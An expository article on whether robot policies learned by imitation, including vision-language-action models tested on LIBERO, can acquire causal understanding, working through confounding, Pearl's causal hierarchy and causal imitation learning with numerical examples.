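# Causal understanding and sensitivity to appearance in learned robot policies

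## Learned robot controllers and the argument against them

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot observes, and any instruction it receives, to its next action. Engineers used to write these functions by hand, but many laboratories and companies now train a neural network to copy recordings of people doing the task. Robots trained this way can turn a sock inside out or peel an orange. Critics object that the network learns whatever correlates with the right motion in the recordings and never learns what causes what, so it fails when those correlations no longer hold.

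The usual illustration is a robot arm that has learned to lift a black bowl onto a plate and succeeds nearly every time. Someone then replaces the bowl with a red one of the same shape and weight, in the same spot. The arm has to make exactly the same motion, because colour does not affect where the rim is or how hard the fingers must close. The policy may still fail, with the hand closing beside the bowl, stopping above it or going somewhere else. The effect of a new colour on a real policy's success rate can be measured only by experiment.

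### From recordings to a policy

Training starts with demonstrations, which record the observation and the action at each moment of a task. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of how demonstrations are collected. An operator either moves one robot arm while a second copies it or wears a headset and holds controllers, and repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. The start-up Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out (Understanding AI, 2026).

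Behavioural cloning treats these recordings as an ordinary supervised learning problem. At each recorded moment $t$ the network receives the observation $o_t$ (camera images, usually with the positions of the joints) and, where there is one, the instruction $\ell$. It outputs an action, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to shrink the gap between that output and the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took. In the simplest version the loss is the average squared gap over all $N$ recorded moments:

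$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t,\ell)-a_t\rVert^2$$

The formula contains no term for the bowl, the plate or the success of the task. A low loss means the network's outputs resemble what the demonstrator did in situations like the recorded ones. This simple approach still dominates. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), credits large-scale learning from demonstration with the most compelling results in general-purpose manipulation. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) calls imitation learning, the wider family that includes cloning, a core mechanism for turning demonstrations into behaviour.

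Squared error can fail when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If half steer left around a cup and half steer right, the output with the lowest average error goes straight through the middle and hits the cup. A diffusion policy avoids this by learning to generate actions like the ones people took, instead of their average. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the corrupted sequence and the observation. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step, until a short movement remains that goes either left or right. Michigan Robotics' *Robot Learning & Foundational Models* describes such policies as generating smooth manipulation trajectories. The target is still the recorded action, so a diffusion policy in its usual form is also behavioural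 cloning.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model adds knowledge from outside robotics. Its builders take a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on demonstrations until it outputs robot actions. Many VLA models produce those actions by a diffusion-like process, so the two labels often overlap. The first VLA model was Google's RT-2 of July 2023, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. It had billions of parameters, compared with 35 million for its predecessor, RT-1. Most of the models that control today's robots keep RT-2's basic architecture.

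### What LIBERO tests

Researchers compare VLA models largely in simulation, and LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023, is a standard benchmark. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes its four suites: LIBERO-Spatial varies where objects are placed, LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot must move, LIBERO-Goal varies what the robot must achieve, and LIBERO-100 includes longer tasks with several steps. The model receives images and a written instruction and outputs seven numbers at a time, which control a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm.

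Typical instructions in LIBERO-Spatial ask the robot to pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin, or the one on the stove, and place it on the plate. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) points out that a scene can hold two identical bowls, so that only the instruction specifies which one to take. In its experiments, the policy generated motions toward the other bowl when the instruction was changed before the arm had moved, but still generated motions toward the first bowl when the instruction was changed later in the run.

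Painting the target bowl red is a less clean test in this set-up than it sounds. Each instruction mentions a "black" bowl, but both bowls are black, so only the location tells them apart. If a tester repaints only the target, the other bowl matches the instruction better than the target does. If the tester repaints both, neither bowl matches the instruction. A clean test has to change the word along with the paint, or use an instruction that never mentions colour.

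The score on LIBERO is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. The simulator checks whether the goal has been achieved and ends the trial when the robot reaches a maximum number of steps. A policy that succeeds in 470 of 500 trials scores 94%, but the score does not show why the other 30 failed. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) inspected trials by hand and found four main kinds of failure. Two were faults in the simulator, which sometimes did not register a completed task and had a collision bug that could leave the bowl stuck to the ramekin. In other trials the model targeted the wrong object. Imprecise movement was the most frequent cause of failure.

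### The argument in steps

1. Training fits policies to correlations, in recorded data, between observations and the demonstrators' actions.
2. Data of this kind do not fix what causes what.
3. Policies therefore come to rely on nuisance factors, features of the scene that do not bear on the right action.
4. When the appearance of the scene changes slightly, the policies fail.
5. These failures show that the policies have no causal model of the task, meaning no representation of what depends on what and of how things would change if someone intervened.

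The conclusion is that more training of the same kind will not supply such a model.

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on imitation learning, illustrates the first four steps of the argument with an example. A person teaches a robot to make coffee, and in every demonstration the cup is next to a bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to track the bowl, or to infer the cup's position from the bowl's, and still grasp the cup every time during training. The recordings are consistent with both a policy that tracks the cup and one that tracks the bowl. Once somebody moves the bowl, the two policies act differently, and the one that tracks the bowl goes wrong.

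Why would training settle on the wrong feature when the right one is also in the picture? *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits the observation into a causal feature $u$, such as the shape and position of the object, and a shortcut feature $v$, such as a background texture that always accompanies it in the training data. An ideal policy satisfies

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u)$$

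In an ideal policy, the object's texture $v$ does not change the probability of any action $a$ once its shape and position $u$ are given. A policy can fall short of this when $u$ and $v$ are correlated in the data and $v$ is easier to learn, even if $u$ predicts the right action better.

The fifth premise infers what a policy contains from what it does. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) makes the same type of inference. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, the arm still went through the grasp at the spot where the bottle usually stood. It also followed nearly the same path as before when the instruction was replaced with strings of random letters. The paper concludes that the model retrieves a memorised pattern of movement and does not ground its actions in language. A defender of the argument would go further and say that a policy with any causal model of grasping would not close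 its gripper on empty space.

### Who makes the argument

Researchers who work on causality state the case most bluntly. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (2024) says that the leading language and vision-language models rest on "correlational statistics" and are unsuitable for robots, which have to plan precisely and explore safely. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of world models, which learn to predict what will happen next from the current state and an action. It argues that existing world models mainly capture "observational regularities" and do not explicitly model causal mechanisms. It calls for robots that evaluate possible interventions, partly in imagination, and revise their causal models based on the results.

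*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) states this conclusion almost word for word, claiming that reliable embodied agency "cannot emerge from purely statistical sequence mimicry alone". Its evidence is slim for a claim about what a whole method of training can never do. The benchmark tests models that reason about plans, not policies that move a robot arm. The paper's own model, trained with special causal supervision, led GPT-6 Astra, the strongest proprietary competitor, by only about two points overall (45.28 to 43.04).

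Roboticists usually take a milder position. *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a review (2026), lists insufficient causal reasoning among the field's open problems because it hinders robots from predicting the physical consequences of their actions. A Chalmers project, *Causal Robot* (2025), set out to make robots understand "why" things happen so that they can learn from their mistakes. *CIVIL* finds that a robot trained on unwanted correlations "will not understand why to take those actions", and proposes a better way to imitate. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* tries to fix the problem by changing the mix of training data. The last two papers accept that robots learn shortcuts but still expect a modified form of imitation to help, so they do not go as far as the argument's conclusion.

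Yann LeCun, the New York University computer scientist who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, partly supports the argument against learned controllers. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. The university's account presents such models as crucial to safe and meaningful action. In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he described a "causal world model" that machines, including robots, could use to work out which interventions would bring about a desired result. Behavioural cloning does not require a policy to predict the effects of its actions. But LeCun also expects machine learning to produce these predictors, so he wants machines to learn something different and does not object to learning from data.

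### Critics with a different complaint

Several prominent sceptics of robot learning do not make the causal argument. Brooks, the clearest case, calls the idea that humanoid robots will match human manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking" because companies train on video and on remotely steered robots, with little or no record of force or contact. He would be unlikely to argue that robots need richer internal models, since he made his name by arguing against complex ones, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes a related point about touch in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*: a person who bumps into a fridge feels it push back, and video does not record that force.

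Holson had listed the lack of force feedback and touch among the limits of learning from demonstration. He has since told Scientific American that robots use their cameras to infer forces from cues such as the bend of a rubber fingertip or of a knife pressed into bread, and that this "works way better than I expected".

Others blame a shortage of data. Ken Goldberg (2025) proposes old-fashioned engineering as the remedy in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot says that robots cannot yet run on their own at scale "because there is not enough data". In the same article, John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots clean floors and check shelves, objects that VLA models are unpredictable black boxes and nowhere near the required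 level of safety. Steve Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, attributes the difficulty to hands, vision, planning and context.

One of these complaints resembles the red bowl example. Understanding AI describes a robot from the company Galbot that takes boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. The robot needed new training for every item added to the stock. A causality researcher could cite this as a failure of understanding. The article treats it as a failure to generalise without large amounts of new data, and does not say what the robot would need to do better.

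### Builders who expect broad data to suffice

The closest thing to a public contest was a debate in May 2025, at the closing session of the robotics conference ICRA in Atlanta. Six roboticists, including Rus, debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation", with Goldberg as host, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. The published version, *Data will solve robotics and automation* by Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), describes the subject as the long-term influence of "model-free methods" trained on large sets of demonstrations. The motion did not mention causes, so someone could vote for it while granting that such policies have no causal model, provided the robots do the work. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* takes the side of data in its title and raises the question of what it would mean to "solve robotics".

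Companies that build general-purpose policies have staked their business on data. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the company has to create its own data sets because the internet has no free supply of robot actions. Gill Pratt, who heads the Toyota Research Institute, claims that the institute's system does more than copy smoothly. In the institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers*, he says that it "understands how to combine different aspects of the skill" to handle situations unlike those in its training. However, according to the institute's notice of a later interview, *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, he warns that real reasoning and the supply of data remain obstacles.

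In the builders' best-known demonstration, Google's researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and told RT-2 to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Hausman, who worked on RT-2 before he co-founded Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that no robot data had included her. The model had learned to link her name to her face from internet data, and had connected that link to the right motion. The same reasoning applies to the bowl. A VLA model's demonstrations may contain only black bowls, but the web images it was trained on contain bowls of every colour, and Hausman thinks that knowledge can carry over to the arm's movements.

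## What causal understanding of a task would be

Whether a robot could gain causal knowledge from web images of red bowls depends on what "causal knowledge" means. Causality researchers use a stricter vocabulary than most people in the debate, and much of it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) wants machines to have a compact, modular representation of their surroundings that they can alter hypothetically to answer "What if?" questions. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) relate the basic concepts of causal inference to transfer and generalisation, meaning how well a learned system performs outside its training data. In this approach, a causal model contains the mechanisms that produce the correlations in the data, and a distribution shift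 results from an intervention on one of those mechanisms.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a function for each that says how its direct causes determine its value. The formal version, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out, has four parts, $\langle U, V, F, P(U)\rangle$. $V$ contains the variables that the model explains, $U$ the background variables whose causes lie outside it, $F$ the functions, and $P(U)$ the probabilities of the background values. Each variable in $V$ gets its value from an assignment

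$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of its direct causes in $V$ and $u_i$ for its background causes. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the list into a graph.

*Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Lee, 2024) gives the example of a block of height $h_b$ resting on a table of height $h_\pi$. The height of the block's centre is then $z_b \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}h_b + h_\pi$. The intervention $do(h_b = 0.6)$ sets the block's height to 0.6, regardless of what would normally determine it. If the table's height is 0.4, the block's centre ends up at 0.7. The dependence runs only one way, so lifting the block until its centre is at 0.9 does not make the block or the table taller.

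$do(X=x)$ replaces the function that normally sets $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function alone. The probability of an outcome after an intervention, $P(y\mid do(x))$, can so differ from $P(y\mid x)$, its probability among the cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is certainly zero. If the person instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is zero with probability 1/6, the same as before the announcement.

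### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Form | A question about a robot and a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y\mid x)$ | The camera shows a black bowl. How likely is it that the bowl stands on the left? |
| Intervention | $P(y\mid do(x))$ | If each finger presses on the rim with 10 newtons, will the bowl come up? |
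| Counterfactual | $P(y_x\mid x',y')$ | The bowl slipped at 5 newtons. Would it have stayed in the hand at 10? |

The last two questions can have different answers because the slip is evidence about friction. Suppose the bowl weighs 4 newtons (about 400 grams) and two fingers hold it when $2\mu G \ge 4$, where $G$ is the force of each finger and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Given the robot's information, $\mu$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. A grip of 10 newtons works if $\mu$ is at least 0.2, which has a probability of 80%. A slip at 5 newtons means $\mu$ is below 0.4, so the probability that 10 newtons would have held this bowl drops to two thirds.

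Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe the general procedure in three steps: the reasoner infers the background conditions from what happened (abduction), changes the action in the model (action), and computes the new result (prediction). Robots can use both of the upper levels. Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, applies interventional reasoning to planning and manipulation, and counterfactual reasoning to explaining afterwards what a robot did.

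A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but Pearl argues that the reverse is not true. Passive observations cannot show what an intervention would do, "regardless of how big the data". Children get past this limit by playing with things, but in his view a cleverer training objective does not get a system past it if the system only optimises some property of the observed data.

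Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning at the level of association and reinforcement learning, which learns from trial and error, at the level of intervention. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning, so under this classification it belongs at association, the lowest level. The fit is imperfect because a demonstration also records how the demonstrator's own interventions affected the bowl. Pearl also allows that researchers can sometimes answer an interventional question from observational data if they add assumptions about which variables cause which.

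### What a robot could know, and what it could ignore

People use "causal understanding" to mean at least three different things in arguments about robots. One is knowledge of which features of the scene made the demonstrator act as she did. If she reached left because the bowl was on the left, her action depended on the bowl's position, not its colour. When a cloned policy gets this wrong, the error is called causal confusion.

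Knowledge of the world concerns how the robot's actions lead to results, such as how finger force and friction determine whether a bowl lifts or slips. A policy can map the right features to the right motion without representing any of this.

Invariance, finally, is not knowledge of anything. It is a property of a policy's outputs. Kaddour and colleagues give a definition that carries over directly to a policy $\pi$. It is invariant to colour if

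$$\pi(x)=\pi(x_c)\quad\text{for every colour } c$$

where $x$ is the actual observation and $x_c$ is the observation the camera would have recorded if someone had set the bowl's colour to $c$ and changed nothing else. A person has to decide beforehand that colour is the thing that should not matter. The definition does not help anyone find out.

A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how well a copier can do without knowledge of the world. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease, and 95% of these show a symptom that the other patients never show. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest. Among patients who took it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to work well. But if the doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would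 survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would.

The doctors' actual practice does better than either, with about 44% of patients surviving by the example's numbers. A machine that learned to prescribe at the same rates, given the same symptom, would also reach 44%. It would have found the feature that caused the doctors' decisions but learned nothing about what the drug does to the body. If the hospital ran out of the drug, the machine could not help choose a substitute. A cloned robot can similarly reproduce actions that the demonstrator chose using causal knowledge, without having that knowledge itself.

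### Two rules for reaching a bowl

Suppose a robot learns from 1,000 demonstrations in which a person reaches for a single bowl. Two helpers each set the table for half of the demonstrations. One always puts the bowl on the left and brings a black one 95% of the time. The other always puts it on the right and brings a white one 95% of the time. The helper is a confounder, a common cause of the bowl's position and colour, neither of which causes the other. The demonstrator looks only at where the bowl is, so position is a cause of the demonstrator's action and colour is only a correlate.

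| | Black bowl | White bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 475 | 25 |
| Right | 25 | 475 |

The rule "black means reach left, white means reach right" gives the demonstrator's action in 950 of the 1,000 cases, and the rule "reach to where the bowl is" gives it in all of them. Deciding each bowl's colour by coin toss would be an intervention, because the toss replaces whatever used to set the colour and so cuts the colour's link to the helper. Each cell of the table would then hold about 250 bowls, so the colour rule would be right about half the time, while the position rule would still always be right.

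The same result follows on paper, without a coin. Let $A$ be the demonstrator's reach, $C$ the colour and $B$ the bowl's position. Among the black bowls in the demonstrations, $P(A=\text{left}\mid C=\text{black})=475/500=0.95$. To find the effect of painting a bowl black, Pearl's method for removing a confounder looks at the black bowls in each position separately, then weights the two results by how common each position is overall:

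$$P(A=\text{left}\mid do(C=\text{black}))=\sum_b P(A=\text{left}\mid C=\text{black},B=b)\,P(B=b)=1\times 0.5+0\times 0.5=0.5$$

The answer for white paint is also 0.5, so paint has no effect on the demonstrator. The calculation uses only the recordings and one assumption about the graph, that position accounts for the whole correlation between colour and reach. It also relies on the 25 black bowls that stood on the right.

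If the correlation is 100%, those 25 bowls do not exist, so the formula's share of left reaches among black bowls on the right cannot be calculated. Both rules reproduce every recorded action with zero loss, and a million more recordings of the same kind would not distinguish them. One demonstration with a black bowl on the right would be enough, provided the demonstrator made no mistake. Without one, the policy can favour the position rule only because of something else, such as other training data or a tendency of the learning method to prefer one kind of rule.

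With a 95% correlation, the position rule has the lower loss when the camera shows clearly where the bowl is, so one might expect training to settle on it. When the view is poor, colour can be the better guide to where the demonstrator will reach. Suppose the policy's best estimate of position from the image gets the side right only 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to colour. When the two cues disagree, colour is right about twice as often as the estimate, so the most accurate policy on the training data always follows colour. Kaddour and colleagues call reliance on such correlations "a feature, not a bug" of ordinary training, since ignoring them would waste information. If a coin flip then decides the colours, this policy's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while a policy that followed the position estimate would have stayed at 90%.

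### When colour matters after all

Colour is irrelevant to the right action in the bowl example, but in many real tasks the same feature can be essential to one part of the task and a nuisance factor in another. Suppose a black bowl and a white bowl are on the table, and the instruction is to pick up the black one. Colour is then one of the causes of the demonstrator's reach, and a policy that ignored it would choose the right bowl half the time. Once the arm is on its way to the correct bowl, though, colour has no bearing on how the fingers should close.

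Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the situation. Lee had a simulated robot learn to stack blocks and intervene on features of the scene to find out which ones were relevant to each skill. In one experiment, only the heights of the target block and an obstructing block varied. Lee's method found two skills, one for free movement and one for obstructed movement. The robot chose between them based on whether the obstructing block was taller than the target, so no fixed list of nuisance factors would have covered both cases.

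Using a feature that is not a cause does not show that a robot lacks causal understanding. A stove ring glows red because it is hot, but painting a cold ring red would not heat it. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point with an espresso machine, where breaking the pressure gauge and setting it to zero does not change the pressure in the boiler. It would still be foolish to ignore a working gauge or a glowing ring. Similarly, ripening changes both the colour and the softness of fruit, so a robot can reasonably use the colour to decide how gently to grip.

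The black bowl's colour was also evidence, as long as the helpers kept to their habits. The difference between a reliable correlation and a spurious one is mostly how widely it holds. Ripening turns a given variety of tomato red in any kitchen, whereas the link between black bowls and the left side ends when a new helper arrives. Even the tomato link fails for varieties that stay green. A robot with a correct causal model would have some basis for judging when to stop trusting a colour, for example under a red lamp.

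New packaging complicates these tests because replacing a matt carton with a glossy pouch, for example, changes the colour and may also change the weight, stiffness and friction. Suppose the weight stays at 4 newtons but friction falls from 0.4 to 0.2. By the formula for the slipping bowl, each finger now needs to apply 10 newtons instead of 5. A policy that repeats the action it used for the carton will drop the pouch. It fails because it did not change its behaviour, which is the opposite of the red-bowl failure. A tester who records only "new packaging, lower success rate" cannot distinguish the two failures. To measure sensitivity to colour, the tester has to change the colour and keep the physical properties fixed.

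### Invariance without understanding, and the reverse

Invariance is not sufficient for causal understanding. An arm that always reaches left is invariant to colour and succeeds in half the trials without any understanding of the task.

A policy trained on randomly coloured bowls is a more serious candidate for causal understanding. Kaddour and colleagues describe such training as a set of interventions on "style", their word for the variables that do not cause the correct output. Random colours break the correlation between colour and reach, which leaves "reach to where the bowl is" as the rule that fits. The policy then passes any test with a repainted bowl, because it responds to the bowl's position, the feature that caused the demonstrator's action. Although it learned to ignore colour by being shown every colour, people presumably learn that colour does not matter to a grasp in much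 the same way, by handling cups of many colours.

The policy may lack knowledge of the world. Its position rule does not predict that the lift will fail if someone glues the bowl to the table. The engineer also judged colour irrelevant and chose to randomise it, which gives the policy no way to judge whether another feature is irrelevant. Kaddour and colleagues caution that such methods exploit "partial causal invariances" for robustness and do not guarantee that a system learns a whole causal graph.

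Invariance is also not necessary for causal understanding. An agent could have a complete and correct model of grasping, covering where the rim has to be, how much force the fingers need and what happens if they slip, but have vision software that places the rim of a red bowl three centimetres too far to the left. The agent would then plan a correct grasp for the wrong position and miss the red bowl, while succeeding every time with a black one. This looks just like the failure in the usual illustration, but the error is in how the agent estimates position from the image. An agent that also had a model of its own camera could correct for the error, but that model would be knowledge about a sensor rather than about the task.

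Good eyesight would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose the robot with the poor view, which sees the correct side 90% of the time, has a full causal model of the helpers, the bowls and the demonstrator. The model includes the fact that colour has no effect on where a bowl stands, but it also includes the helpers' habits, so the robot sensibly relies on colour and is right 95% of the time. Its reach changes when someone repaints the bowl, and its success rate falls to 50% if a coin secretly starts to decide the colours, just as it would for a policy that has only learned the colour rule. If both are told about the coin, the robot with the causal model can go back to its own view of the bowl and recover to 90%, while the other policy cannot use the information.

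## Whether demonstrations can teach cause and effect

Telling a robot about the coin helps only if the robot already has a causal model. The second premise of the argument is that a robot cannot learn such a model from recordings of observations and actions, because the same recordings are consistent with different causal models.

### One table, two causal directions

Suppose a data set records, for each attempt, whether the workbench lamp was on and whether the operator closed the gripper.

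| | Gripper closed | Gripper open |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 40% | 10% |
| Lamp off | 10% | 40% |

The lamp may be the operator's signal. It is on half the time, and she closes the gripper in 80% of the cases when it is on and 20% of the cases when it is off. Or the gripper may work the lamp through a faulty switch. She then closes the gripper half the time, and the lamp is on in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others. With $L$ for "lamp on" and $C$ for "gripper closed", both explanations give the same table:

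$$P(L)\,P(C\mid L)=0.5\times 0.8=0.4=P(C)\,P(L\mid C)$$

The two explanations predict different results if someone else closes the gripper. $P(L\mid do(C))$ is 0.5 if the lamp is a signal and 0.8 if the gripper controls the lamp. A larger data set would give more precise estimates of the four percentages but would not favour either explanation.

The time stamps in robot recordings help because an effect cannot come before its cause. If the lamp always lights before the gripper moves, that rules out the faulty switch. But a conveyor might both light the lamp and deliver the part that the operator picks up. Unplugging the lamp would stop the operator only if she was responding to it, and recordings of the lamp and the gripper alone do not show whether she was.

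### What the causal hierarchy theorem covers

The causal hierarchy theorem, by Bareinboim and colleagues, generalises this problem to Pearl's three levels. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem formally. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every other model that agrees with that one on all the lower-level questions also agrees on all the higher-level ones. The theorem is that the models for which this happens have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

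*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that there are no such exceptions for the step from association to intervention. Without assumptions, no distribution of observations determines the result of every intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with $n$ variables in which a fixed number of bits can be enough to answer the observational questions, but answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with $n^2$. This is a worst case, and an ordinary kitchen task may be much easier.

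The theorem shows that observations cannot answer every interventional question, but they can still answer some. It also applies only when no assumptions are made, and people usually make some. The earlier calculation of what black paint does to the demonstrator needed one assumption about the graph, and the order of events in time is another possible assumption. The theorem also does not prevent a network from learning the right rule, since training may happen to favour that rule even when the data do not prove it.

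### The demonstrator's own interventions

The theorem also concerns data at the level of association. Demonstrations fit that level imperfectly because they record the effects of the operator's own interventions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that passively received data need not be observational. For example, someone who reads about an experiment in a paper still learns the results of an intervention.

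This is a good reply to the second premise as critics usually put it, but it works only when the operator's choices do not depend on hidden facts that also affect the result. Take two bowls that look the same and weigh 4 and 8 newtons. With two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the light one needs 5 newtons from each finger and the heavy one needs 10. The operator set the table herself and knows which is which, so she uses the right force every time and never drops a bowl. If each bowl appears in half of the recordings, then

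$$P(\text{lift}\mid G=5)=1\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{lift}\mid do(G=5))=0.5$$

where $G$ is the force of each finger. She intervened in every trial, and the recordings still give the wrong answer about force, because the bowl's weight is a confounder.

Writing the weight on each bowl would remove the confounding, but the recordings would still contain no attempt to lift the heavy bowl with 5 newtons, so they could not show that it slips. Robot data sets often lack such failures because operators aim to succeed. For instance, the recordings that Physical Intelligence used for its sock task were all successes. An operator who sometimes chose the force at random would drop more bowls but produce better evidence about the effect of force.

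### When copying succeeds anyway

A cloned policy does not need to represent the effects of force if it can copy a demonstrator who understands them. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when this is possible. In the simplest case, the learner observes everything that directly determined the demonstrator's action, and no hidden factor influences both that action and anything else in the model. A learner that matches the demonstrator's probability of taking each action, given those observations, then gets the same results, which justifies behavioural cloning in such cases.

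Their general condition covers learners that see less than the demonstrator. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the result. Draw the causal graph and delete every arrow that leaves $X$, so that any remaining association between $X$ and $Y$ has a source other than the action's effect. Given only the graph, copying can be relied on to match the demonstrator exactly when the learner observes some set of variables $Z$, none of them affected by the action, for which

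$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)\ \text{in the graph without arrows out of } X$$

This means that $X$ and $Y$ are independent once $Z$ is known. The learner should then copy $P(x\mid z)$.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with drones that film cars on a highway. The film shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail lights of the car in front, to which the driver behind reacts. In their numerical version, the driver always receives a reward of 1, while a policy that reproduces $P(x\mid z)$ perfectly receives 0.5 on average. If the tail light influenced the driver but did not affect whether her acceleration was right, its absence from the film would do no harm.

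The two-bowl example fails the condition because the bowl's weight affects both the operator's force and whether the bowl lifts, and the camera does not show the weight. A policy trained with squared error would output the average force, 7.5 newtons, which lifts the light bowl and drops the heavy one. A diffusion policy would choose 5 or 10 newtons at random, so it would lift the light bowl every time and the heavy one half the time. Its success rate would be 75%, compared with the operator's 100%.

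The way people collect demonstrations therefore matters. An operator who works through the robot's cameras has roughly the same information the policy will have, while one who stands beside the robot or holds the object can act on things that no camera records. The missing touch data that Brooks complains about is thus also a causal problem, because touch can influence what the demonstrator does without appearing in the data.

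Copying a demonstrator and predicting the effects of actions are separate abilities. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the demonstrator scores 1 because she acts on a coin toss that only she can see. If the results were recorded, the learner could calculate the effect of every policy it could follow, but none would score above 0.5.

The condition guarantees success only in the environment where the demonstrator worked, and only for observations whose $P(x\mid z)$ the learner knows. If every bowl in the recordings was black, the learner has no $P(x\mid z)$ for a red one, so a policy can satisfy the condition and still fail when the bowl is painted red.

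### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Hidden facts cause a further problem for policies that base each action on a record of what has happened so far. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is then trained on recordings of her choices and their results, which don't include where the prize was beforehand. In these recordings, opening either box always leads to the prize.

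As a prediction of what the expert will find, this is correct. But if the model itself has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. It treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, as it rightly would with the expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which carries no information about the hidden location $\theta$:

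$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

Knowing that this is the right calculation requires knowing the direction of causation. If a magician slipped the prize into whichever box someone opened, location and choice would match just as perfectly in the recordings, but opening a box would determine where the prize is.

A second example shows how the error can build up over time. A slot machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that does not know which arm is best can update its estimate after each pull in two ways, where $o$ is the outcome:

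$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

Suppose it pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. Under the first formula, the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because an expert would probably not have pulled a bad arm. Under the second formula, it falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each. Two of the three runs with the first formula settled on a wrong arm. With the second formula, every run chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

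To train a network to do this, they propose "counterfactual teaching". The network predicts what the expert would do, takes an action of its own and stores that action in its memory. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done, and the lower the probability the network gave her action, the larger the penalty in training. The expert must be present during training, because once the network takes a different action from the one in a recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action does not help, since the hidden fact may have been different there. More data would not solve this, and in 2021 the group regarded it as an open problem.

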